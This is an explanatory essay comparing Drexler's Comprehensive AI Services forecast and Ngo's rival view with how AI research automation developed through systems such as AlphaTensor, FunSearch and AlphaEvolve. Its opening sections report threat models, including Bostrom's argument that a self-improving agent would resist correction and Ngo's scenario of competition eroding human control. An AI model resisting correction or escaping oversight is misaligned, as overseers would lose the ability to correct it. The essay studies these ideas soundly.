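# How AI research automation developed from 2023 to 2026, compared with the predictions of the Comprehensive AI Services model

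## The services model and its forecast of automated research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems for research tasks such as proposing ideas, writing and running experiments, proving theorems, designing algorithms and reporting results. People have argued most about automating research on AI itself, because a system that speeds up AI research also speeds up the arrival of its own successors. For about fifty years, most writers on that prospect pictured a single machine that rewrites itself. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a different forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He predicted that AI would take over AI research one task at a time, through many systems that each provide a service. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), or the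 services model for short. In this model, general capability comes from the many systems together, including some that develop new systems, and general-purpose agents can be built but are not needed.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) compares the services model to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued for atomically precise manufacturing over self-replicating machines, and the services model is similarly an alternative to an AI that improves itself. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, and his objections amount to a rival forecast.

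Drexler's expectations can be compared with six kinds of system built between 2023 and 2026: evolutionary program-search systems, laboratory science systems, mathematics systems, pipelines that write papers, coding agents, and machine-learning research systems.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

An AI model is a trained neural network, and its weights are the numbers set during training. Developers train a specialised model for one task or narrow domain, such as predicting protein structures, and a general model on broad data. Users then apply the general model to many tasks by prompting it (giving it written instructions) or with modest further training. A general model on its own only maps an input to an output. To do research, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model in such a loop that chooses its own next steps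 and uses tools until a task is done.

A bounded task, such as translating a page, has a stated goal and limits on time, resources and scope. An open-ended goal, such as making a company as valuable as possible, lacks those limits. An evaluator is a program, experiment or proof checker that scores candidate results automatically, so a system can try thousands of them without a person reading each one. Inner misalignment means that a trained system pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. It matters for the services model because bounding a task limits what people ask a system to do, but may not control the goal the system learned in training.

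Drexler predicted weak demand for what he calls AGI agents, but not for agents in general, so any assessment of his forecast has to distinguish the two. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can. By "AGI agent" he means a single opaque, autonomous system that contains all the capabilities, pursues goals in the world and modifies itself. A program that writes and tests software unaided for a day is an agent in the ordinary sense, but not an AGI agent in Drexler's sense.

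### The machine that designs its successor

Drexler opposed a picture that goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why this might go badly. He argued that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to stay in existence, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. An agent that improved itself while pursuing a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reasons to resist correction and would become increasingly able to do so.

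Drexler agrees that AI systems could come to outperform people at developing AI, and that progress could then accelerate with no obvious limit, but he disputes that this feedback has to run inside one system. His argument starts by assuming that advances in AI let people automate all human tasks bit by bit. Any part of AI research that remains unautomated is a human task, so advances in AI will let people automate all of AI research bit by bit.

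That argument is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to establish the services model. It applies equally well to one general system that takes over research tasks one after another and to a thousand separate systems. To get to services, Drexler needs two further premises. The first is that the tasks of AI research are loosely coupled and none requires universal competence, since people can work on training algorithms, benchmarks, network architectures or chip designs with limited knowledge of the rest. The second is that packing all this work into an agent saves nothing. An agent able to improve itself without limit must contain the equivalent of a fully automated research programme. Putting the programme inside an agent hides its complexity and adds engineering problems, because its parts must then be tightly integrated and act autonomously.

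The premise about boxes seems sound, but it shows only that an agent would be no simpler than the services, not whether it would be much harder to build once the services exist. The premise about loose coupling is an uncertain empirical claim, and most of the disagreement between Drexler and Ngo is about whether it is true.

The evidence available in 2019 was modest. Drexler could point to work from 2017 in which researchers used automated search to tune the settings of training runs, discover new rules for adjusting a network's weights, and find better building blocks for networks. People still defined the space that each search explored. Drexler expected that defining new search spaces and making fundamental innovations in architecture and training would depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he thought automating the narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human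 ideas.

### How separate services could amount to general intelligence

Drexler argues that a collection of systems that each do one job can have general intelligence, because general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and developing a capability is itself a job. When a customer requests something that no existing service covers, some systems interpret the request, suggest ways of meeting it and ask for clarification. Others design, train and test a candidate service, and others monitor it after release and collect user feedback for the next version. The collection gains a new capability without any component altering itself. Drexler therefore says that "comprehensive" in his model means much the same as "general" in AGI.

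Section 39 of his report describes the idea geometrically. Each possible task is a point in a space of many dimensions, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile covering a region of that space, and broader services are larger tiles. Gaps between tiles are tasks that nobody has built a service for. A request that falls into a gap passes to a deeper layer of systems that adapt or train services on demand. These systems cover wider regions but need more time, data and computation. Full AI research systems form a still deeper layer, which covers more of the space and takes more resources to use.

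Drexler intends this partly as a way of thinking and partly as a design. Neural networks already represent words, images and products as vectors, that is, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. Developers could train a network to place tasks and services in one shared space and send each task to the services nearest to it. The commonest measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

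$$\text{sim}(t, s) = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

where $t$ is the vector for the task and $s$ the vector for a service. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. For two random vectors in a space of many dimensions it is nearly always close to 0, so a clearly positive value carries information. Scale was no obstacle even then: he cites a method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, and that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products.

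Looking up a service is easier than working out which service a task needs. A request to translate a sentence contains nearly all the information a router needs to choose one. When the request is to find out why a training run failed, choosing the right specialist probably requires solving much of the problem first. Drexler expects high-level services to do this work by delegating to narrower ones and coordinating them. The geometric model of service lookup doesn't settle whether a coordinator can do that without broad competence of its own.

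### Six claims that evidence can check

Drexler wrote the report as a series of separate documents between 2016 and 2018. Much of it discusses what could happen or what people should build, but Sections 10 to 12, with support from other sections, contain six claims specific enough to compare with what laboratories later did.

1. Diverse, specialised tools automate research. Drexler expects developers to apply specialised competencies to separate development tasks, and he extends the point well beyond AI. Biomedical research draws on so many distinct areas of competence that he finds it hard to imagine developers treating even cancer research as one task for "a generic system" to learn. If a single model turned out to write the code, read the literature and plan the experiments, that would count against the claim as he words it.

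2. Automation keeps the familiar division of research into visible tasks. In his scheme for AI development, a developer picks components and training methods, composes them into an architecture, trains it on data for the task, measures the results and revises. Automation puts a system in a person's place at one step after another, and the steps remain. He describes engineering design the same way: a conversation with the client, a translation of wishes into a formal specification, then a loop that generates, simulates and scores candidate designs and stores the useful ones in a library. Counter-evidence would be a system that does good research in a way that no longer separates into steps people can inspect.

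3. Agents are optional, and general ones find little demand. Customers value an AI system for what it does for them, no single service needs every competence, and so he sees little reason to pay for an agent that has them all. Economic and military competition do not, in his view, call for one either. He makes two concessions. Stable, task-oriented agents are among the products he expects services to deliver. And so many people want to realise the dream of AGI that he thinks someone probably will, unless others actively prevent it. The claim is therefore about practical need, and it would fail if general agents did the work better or more cheaply than a collection of services.

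4. Systems that develop AI stay separate from their products, and none modifies itself. In Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". A translation service does not have to carry the machinery that trained it, and developers can freeze each released version. Self-driving cars are his example. A fleet of $N$ cars gathers a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one car would need, a central process learns from all of it, and engineers test the upgrade before any car receives it.

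5. People move from implementation to describing tasks and judging results. Drexler distinguishes participation, in which people act inside the research loop and may slow it down, from guidance, in which they set objectives and assess results, and from monitoring, in which they watch for trouble and can intervene. He argues that full automation of basic AI research could dispense with participation and keep the other two outside the loop, where they need cause no delay. He gives no dates. The claim could fail in either direction: people might go on doing the implementation, or they might stop setting the goals.

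6. Optimisation sharpens task focus. The harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, Drexler argues, the less of anything else it will contain. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers, a bus will never set a speed record, and an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Well-optimised components of an AI development system, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

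The services model still includes recursive improvement, because a system that builds AI is itself a product of research and can help build its successor. Drexler says only that this improvement happens across the technology as a whole, much as today's research community improves its own tools, and that no single system improves "itself". He also grants that people may naturally call the process self-modification when new code automatically replaces old code and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system. The difference between the services model and self-modifying AI therefore depends partly on where an observer draws the system's boundary. It also depends on practical facts that are the same for every observer, namely whether a stage of testing and release comes between a system and its improved version, and whether anyone can halt the process at that stage.

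The claim about optimisation carries the most weight for safety, and it rests on a condition. Drexler attaches it to objectives with bounds in space, time and scope, and to measures of success that charge for resources and for unintended effects. A simple model shows how much the condition matters. Suppose developers choose a system to minimise $E + \lambda C$, where $E$ is its error on the task, $C$ is what it costs to train and run, and $\lambda$ is the weight they give to cost. They will drop a capability if losing it raises the error by less than it saves:

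$$\Delta E < \lambda \, \Delta C$$

Under this rule, an ability disappears if it is costly and does little for the task. Broad knowledge may meet neither condition. It can help with the task, and Drexler himself says that translation improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering. It can also be cheap per use. Drexler stresses this point for cars, where spreading the cost of learning over a fleet of $N$ reduces it to $1/N$ per car. By the same arithmetic, a developer with $N$ different tasks can save by training one broad model and using it for all of them. The argument therefore predicts narrow systems where breadth is expensive relative to what it contributes, which depends on the technology available at the time.

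### Narrow components, or narrow roles

How well the forecast did depends heavily on what has to be narrow. The text supports two readings.

On the strong reading, the components are narrow systems trained for different tasks, and breadth appears only when they work together. Drexler states this most clearly in Section 38, where he writes that current AI systems are specialised and that "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He expects diminishing returns from stretching one system over the full diversity of human knowledge, and says it is hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system could mean on that scale. In Section 17, he considers training one system from end to end (on the final result alone, without separately designed parts) to converse, drive vehicles and do AI research. He thinks it implausible that this would be the best way to get witty conversation and skilful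 driving. In Section 39, he adds that it would be surprising if any one network architecture were optimal for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French.

These passages rest on an analogy with human organisations. Drexler points out that superhuman competence already exists in companies whose staff divide the labour. A chemist and a financial manager can train in parallel because neither needs much of what the other knows. He also cites a 2017 machine translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a manager component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise without anyone assigning them subjects. The analogy with firms is weaker than the rest of his case. People specialise partly because a human life is too short to learn everything, and a machine that can read the literature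 of both fields in one training run does not face that limit in the same form. The translation system is also mixed evidence, since all its experts were parts of one network trained for one job.

On the weak reading, only the roles and tasks are narrow, and any model may fill them. Drexler advises readers in the title of Section 3 to "focus on services, not implementations". In the introduction, he borrows the software engineering principle that a program that calls a service should depend on what the service does and never on how it works inside. He allows in Section 7 that developers may train systems with general, human-like learning abilities and then apply the resulting skills to bounded tasks. Elsewhere he describes the systems he has in mind as "differentiated (but not necessarily narrow)".

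In Section 21, Drexler argues that "bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". His example is machine translation, a tightly bounded task in which a system takes in one string of text and produces another. To translate really well, a system would have to know about human motives, sport, cultural references and technical subjects, and Drexler sees no danger in supplying all of that knowledge. He reports that Google's researchers trained a single network on twelve language pairs, with no more parameters than they had used for one pair, and that it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. He also expects the best division of expertise among modules to be soft, with a chemistry module drawing on mathematics, and a module for the history of chemistry drawing on chemistry and general history. He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation in combining broad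 knowledge with tight bounds.

The two readings make different predictions for five of the six claims. On the changing role of people they agree.

| Claim | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools automate research | Separate research tasks have separately trained models | One general model may fill many roles, each with its own instructions, tools and tests |
| Research keeps its visible tasks | The boundaries between tasks are also boundaries between models | The boundaries lie in the workflow, where people can inspect what crosses them |
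| Agents are optional | Agents have narrow competence | A general model may run as an agent on a bounded task |
| Development stays separate from products | One set of systems builds, another set serves | A model may help to build its successor, with testing and release in between |
| Optimisation sharpens focus | Off-task abilities are missing from the weights | Off-task abilities remain, and off-task behaviour is rare |

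Section 3 supports both readings because it says that developers "will or readily could" implement different services as substantially distinct systems. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) took the report to describe a world in which developers train a new model for each task, but allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. The phrase "readily could" also makes the forecast hard to test, because no record of what developers built can refute a claim about what they could have built. Section 4 adds to this difficulty by presenting the model as both a description of AI development and a recommendation for it. If laboratories built something else, a defender of the model can reply that they should have followed the recommendation.

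The weak reading is much harder to refute than the strong one, but it risks becoming empty. If a general model with a one-line instruction counts as a service, nearly everything does. The reading keeps some content if the tasks have real limits, the connections between them remain open to inspection, and an agent with an open-ended goal could add little to what a pool of such services can do. Drexler's hopes for safety mostly depend on these same features, so the forecast would have little value if it could be defended only by giving them up.

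### Ngo's rival forecast

Ngo published his comments in January 2019, the same month as the report, and agreed with much of it. He expected AI services to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He suggested this could happen if, for example, deep learning kept succeeding where data is plentiful but did not learn to reason in general ways. A system might then imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. He disagreed with Drexler about what comes next, arguing that powerful services are hard to make individually safe and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

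One of Ngo's reasons is that many complex tasks do not decompose. To write his comments, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading, drew on wide background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how to divide the understanding of an idea among several services, or how a service that understood it could pass that understanding to another that wrote essays. Ngo allows that an advanced AI might have modules, but argues that a system will not be competitive if people must specify, or even understand, the modules and their interfaces, when the alternative is to let training find whatever arrangement works. End-to-end training was already outperforming hand-designed structure on the comparatively simple tasks of the time. He adds that if a module can be anything that does useful computation, then each lobe of the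 human brain is a "service", and calling it one does not improve safety.

Ngo next argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services end up needing similar faculties, building them once, in one system, would be more efficient. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, since nobody would have to retrain it for each one. Ngo thinks such a system would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers had been worrying about, rather than a service.

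Ngo's argument from training efficiency is strong against narrow components but much weaker against narrow roles. Someone who holds the weak reading can accept that one set of weights will serve everywhere and still expect people to use it in bounded jobs whose boundaries can be inspected. Training efficiency is a reason to share a model, but Ngo needs his other arguments to explain why anyone would give that model one overarching goal.

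The most important of these is that pressure for efficiency will push people out of decision-making. Ngo imagines a chief executive who takes strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once the executive can no longer improve on either AI's work, the company has no reason to keep them. The separate systems then consolidate into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners may well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In the report, however, Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. He argues that people will hand over control of tactical decisions where speed matters, such as those in missile defence or high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions leave people time to choose, and an AI good enough to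 make excellent decisions can offer them excellent options instead. This argument is most convincing for a head of state. A research project involves thousands of smaller choices, such as which experiment to run next or which result to believe. Each has low stakes, and delegating them saves a lot of time, so the pressure Ngo describes should appear there first.

Ngo also argues that even if each module is bounded, an overseer has to combine the modules for each new task. The overseer needs a broad understanding of the world, and it may need to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it has goals, it can use the modules to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply by dividing the overseer into bounded services too, which brings the dispute back to how well such a division competes.

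Drexler and Ngo disagree about things that can be observed. Drexler expects dividing work into known tasks to help performance, because well-trained components are robust and can be reused in new contexts, while Ngo expects it to become a handicap as systems improve. Drexler also expects people to keep choosing the goals, but Ngo expects competition to gradually erode that control. Ngo thought the services model described the early steps towards AGI well, but was less accurate about the later period, which concerned him most. Good results for services in the early years therefore fit both forecasts, so the direction of change from 2023 to 2026 is better evidence for comparing them than the results from any one year.

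### Four questions for every case

A label such as "AI scientist" or "multi-agent system" fits either forecast. Telling them apart takes four pieces of information about each system.

Which reading the evidence supports depends on what developers trained and for what purpose. Training a model for one research task supports the strong reading, while using an off-the-shelf general model without further training can support only the weak reading. In intermediate cases, such as a general model trained further on proofs or code, it matters whether the extra training produced a specialist or made the model better generally.

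The task-specific part of an AI system may lie in its weights, prompt, tools, evaluator or workflow (the fixed sequence of steps that the scaffold imposes). Two systems that look equally specialised from outside can differ completely in this respect. One may contain a network that can only do its job. The other may contain a general model, a page of instructions and a program that checks answers, and its owner could switch it to a different job in an afternoon by changing the instructions and the checker. Drexler's argument that optimisation removes off-task abilities applies to the first system but hardly at all to the second.

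To study the effect of simplifying the scaffold or replacing the model, researchers use an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributed. If performance falls sharply when they merge several roles into one, the division of labour was helping, as Drexler would predict. If a plain loop around a newer model does as well as an elaborate scaffold around an older one, that supports Ngo's view. But a structure that helps a weak model may do nothing for a strong one. Several roles also often use more computation than one, so a fair comparison has to give both versions the same amount.

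Drexler expects people to keep choosing the questions and judging the answers while giving up most of the work in between. An automated evaluator complicates this, because it can accept or reject thousands of results with nobody watching. Still, whoever wrote the evaluator decided what would count as success, which is guidance in Drexler's sense even if that person never looks at any of the candidates. By contrast, when a system proposes its own problems and another model grades the results, people may approve the budget and read the final report without having described the task or judged the work.

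## Evolutionary program search

Research is easiest to automate where a program can check the answer, and evolutionary program search depends on such a check. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones become starting points for further rewriting. This method also allows an unusually direct comparison between a specialised model and a general one, because Google DeepMind tried both on the same mathematical problem.

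### A specialist for multiplying matrices

The problem is to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The school method needs 64 for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Using it twice, first on blocks of a 4×4 matrix and then within each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49. Schemes of this kind correspond to ways of splitting a fixed three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, $\mathcal{T}_n$, into $R$ simple terms:

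$$\mathcal{T}_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

Each term stands for one multiplication. The vectors $u$ and $v$ give the combinations of entries from the two matrices to multiply, and $w$ gives the entries of the result to which the product is added. A scheme can be applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, so the number of operations needed to multiply large $N \times N$ matrices grows as $N^{\log_n R}$, and saving one multiplication in a small case lowers that growth rate.

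Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the splitting into a game for one player. Each move subtracts one term from the array and loses a point, so the best game is the shortest one that ends with all zeros. They trained a neural network to play it and named the system AlphaTensor. The network learned from the system's own past games and from a large set of artificial arrays, which the researchers made by adding random terms together so that they knew a solution in advance. One network handled every matrix size up to 5. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the count for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76, but the 4×4 case stayed at 49.

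AlphaTensor is a fully specialised model. Its network takes an array as input, outputs three vectors and has no other use. If research automation had continued to rely on models like this, it would have fitted the strong reading of Drexler's forecast well.

### FunSearch leaves the model alone

A year later, DeepMind's *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a different approach that uses a language model without any training on the problem at hand. The model was a version of PaLM 2 that Google had trained further on code. For each problem, the researchers wrote an evaluator and usually a skeleton program, and left one short function for the model to write.

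One of the FunSearch problems is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a collection of vectors with $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors lie on a line. A human-written skeleton builds the collection greedily by repeatedly adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break this rule. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities. At each step, the loop prompts the model with two earlier versions of that function, ordered by score, to write a better one. Starting from a function that gave every vector the same priority, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

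Runs like this took around a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code, and they picked a fast model over a better one. Although a fairly general model had replaced the specialist, its breadth contributed little. Most of the knowledge of the problem was in the skeleton and the evaluator, and the rest of the work was large-scale trial and error.

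### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the successor, uses much stronger general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is faster and generates most of the ideas, while Pro occasionally generates better ones. The user provides a working program, marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores each new version on one or more measures. The starting program can be crude. For matrix multiplication, it was a standard numerical optimiser that searches for ways to split $\mathcal{T}_n$.

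The controller starts each cycle by drawing a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, instructions for making changes, and any background the user has added, such as research papers. The model replies with edits, each of which replaces a specific passage of the parent program. In the matrix runs, these edits changed the optimiser, added random noise to help it explore, and introduced a penalty that pushed the entries of the solution towards integers and half-integers.

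The evaluator then runs the edited program. For matrices, it tries several sizes, each from several random starting points, and records the smallest number of multiplications reached and how often the program reached it. It rounds the entries first so that a successful split is exact. Weak candidates are dropped after a quick early test, before the longer ones, because a full evaluation can take on the order of 100 hours of computing.

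Finally, the controller stores the program and its scores in the database, where later cycles can use it. The database keeps good programs of different kinds, in partly separate populations ("islands"), so that one early success doesn't take over the search. The changes that produced the matrix results took 15 successive mutations, many more than a person would be likely to supervise one by one.

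Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of hundreds of lines, and its evaluations can take hours. FunSearch used millions of samples and did not benefit from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve seems to need fewer samples because each one is better, but too many things changed between the systems to attribute the whole difference to the model.

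Their ablations are cleaner evidence. When they replaced the mix of models with a single small one on matrix multiplication and kept the rest of the system, results were clearly worse for the same computing budget. Results also got worse when they stopped feeding earlier programs back into the loop, removed background from the prompt, allowed changes to only one function, or stopped the model from revising its own instructions. The stronger model was therefore one of several parts that mattered. The test used three runs per setting on one problem, so it can't establish how the gain would continue with still better models.

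### The general system against the specialist

AlphaEvolve improved the best known multiplication count for 14 matrix sizes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting in 56 years. Some earlier schemes also use fewer than 49, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices. Used recursively, the new scheme lowers the exponent in the formula above from about 2.807 to 2.792.

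Matej Balog, who worked on both AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, told VentureBeat that the team was surprised to see the more general technology get better results. This counts against the strong reading of the services model, because a general model with no special training in matrix multiplication outperformed a network that DeepMind had trained for exactly that task three years earlier.

Some of AlphaEvolve's advantage over AlphaTensor came from searching a larger space. Fawzi and colleagues ran AlphaTensor in arithmetic modulo 2 and with real numbers, and allowed only entries from a small fixed set, such as the integers from −2 to 2. The 48-multiplication scheme uses complex numbers, so AlphaTensor could not have found it in that space. AlphaEvolve also only matched the existing records for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

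Another reading of the result is more favourable to Drexler. AlphaEvolve wrote a numerical program that only splits arrays, and that program found the scheme. Drexler expected systems that develop AI to produce focused tools on demand, as AlphaEvolve did here, but he also expected those systems to be diverse and specialised, whereas AlphaEvolve is general.

The same setup could be adapted quickly to different subjects. Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, reports that most of these experiments took only hours to set up. AlphaTensor, by contrast, needed a new network architecture and a training run for a single family of problems.

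### From Google's data centres to a product

Google has used the system on its own infrastructure, and one result is short enough to print. When a job arrives at a data centre, a scheduler has to pick a machine. Let $c$ be the processor capacity the job needs as a fraction of what the machine has free, and $m$ the same fraction for memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

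and the scheduler prefers the highest. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when $c = m$, so they favour machines where the job would use up processor and memory in step, without leaving one stranded when the other runs out. Engineers tested the rule in a simulator, then on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and then deployed it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning approach partly because people can read and debug it.

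AlphaEvolve also made a piece of code used to train Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. So Gemini has helped slightly to train its successors. The improvement was code that engineers could test and release in the ordinary way, which fits Drexler's claim that development stays separate from its products. A third result, a simplified circuit for Google's AI chips, is less impressive because other design software later in the process independently found the same simplification.

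By 2026 chip designers were using AlphaEvolve as a regular tool, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May. The report also says the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Google opened a private preview to outside customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and made the product available to everyone on 9 July 2026. The launch post, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), lists customers in logistics, finance and chip design, among others. The payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its training pipelines after the system had explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks. The warehouse operator FM Logistic improved its routing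 by 10.4%. These are a vendor's success stories, so they are decent evidence that the method transfers between industries but poor evidence of how often it works.

### How much the search machinery adds

A plain loop could also show a general model its previous attempts and their scores. The question for the services model is whether the rest of the structure (archives, islands, rules for choosing parents) improves on such a loop. AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so outside researchers have mostly tested two open systems of the same type. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, adds rules for choosing parents, rejecting near-duplicates and switching between models, all to reduce the number of samples it needs.

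*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. Conditioned sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, asks for another batch, and repeats. Unlike evolutionary selection, neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents for new ones. The comparison used nine of the mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and each method had a budget of $20 per problem, the same minimal prompts and models from the Gemini 2.5 family.

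Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine: four wins, two ties and three losses. Independent sampling managed four of nine. Some of the results, with AlphaEvolve's for reference:

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
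| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated one problem, the uncertainty inequality from Fourier analysis, so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. Every method, including AlphaEvolve, had previously lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the reformulation, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, a gain about twenty times that from search. The prompt also affected results on circle packing, where ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three out of three runs with a prompt full of expert hints and in one out of three with a minimal prompt. If only one method in a comparison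 had such hints, its search algorithm would get credit for knowledge that a person supplied.

The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a difference of one win in nine could be luck. They probably didn't run the system badly, since one of its creators helped.

A more serious difficulty is the kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve reached 593 in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, while the simple methods reached only 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup. Unlike the simple methods, it also gave each evolved program the best arrangement so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it, so progress accumulated over generations. In Novikov and colleagues' ablation, the kissing problem was one of the two where removing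 evolution made results worse. ShinkaEvolve's 402 suggests that evolutionary machinery isn't enough to match AlphaEvolve's result on a $20 budget. It could still help a lot in long runs on problems where each solution builds on the last, but nobody outside Google has tested that at AlphaEvolve's scale.

A later study, *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), measured the cost of evolutionary search more carefully. It gave each method a budget per problem of 600,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. That was about four dollars' worth with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model call counted toward the budget, including calls that wrote no program. The study tested the methods on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming-contest problems with no known exact solution, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. Methods had access to their results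 on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

The best simple method was independent refinement, which writes a program from the problem statement, revises it over up to six turns using test results and error messages, then starts over. It scored 158 points above Xu and colleagues' adaptation of ShinkaEvolve's code and 133 above taking the best of many unrevised programs. In a separate batch, scored under slightly more lenient rules, it beat an adaptation of OpenEvolve by 207 points. Xu and colleagues report that their own method, FlashEvolve, which builds later attempts on the best program so far, scored 140 points above the ShinkaEvolve adaptation but no better than independent refinement.

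The token counts explain much of the gap. Programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt that asked for a new program, so the token budget allowed only 27 programs to be tested per problem, compared with 54 for refinement. But with twice the tokens, the port tested more programs than FlashEvolve had and still scored 108 points lower, so it also gained less from each program.

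The two studies agree that the archive isn't worth using at small budgets, but they disagree about the value of revision. On a ten-problem subset of ALE-Bench, Gideoni and colleagues found that unrevised samples beat ShinkaEvolve on eight problems. Xu and colleagues found that unrevised samples scored about the same as ShinkaEvolve and that refinement scored well above both. Their sample is larger and their accounting stricter, so more weight should go to their result, which is that letting the model see how its program failed improves scores. The size of the benefit depends on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, all the methods they tried finished within 42 points of each other, though they didn't run the two archive-based systems with that model, and they used their own ports of both. More search can still raise scores. ALE-Agent, which runs about a thousand generations per problem, scored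 1,879 on the ten-problem subset at about $100 per problem, and FlashEvolve scored 1,504 and 1,442 in two batches at about $4.40.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 recorded runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard optimiser with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score that the full run eventually reached, which suggests that much of the apparent discovery late in a run is inefficient parameter tuning.

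These results fit Ngo's expectation that hand-designed structure becomes a handicap as models improve. But the researchers removed a search procedure around one general model. None of these evolutionary search systems had divided the work among specialists with different knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about whether that kind of division helps, which was the core of Drexler's case. They do count against the idea that a general model needs an elaborate system around it to do useful work on a well-defined problem.

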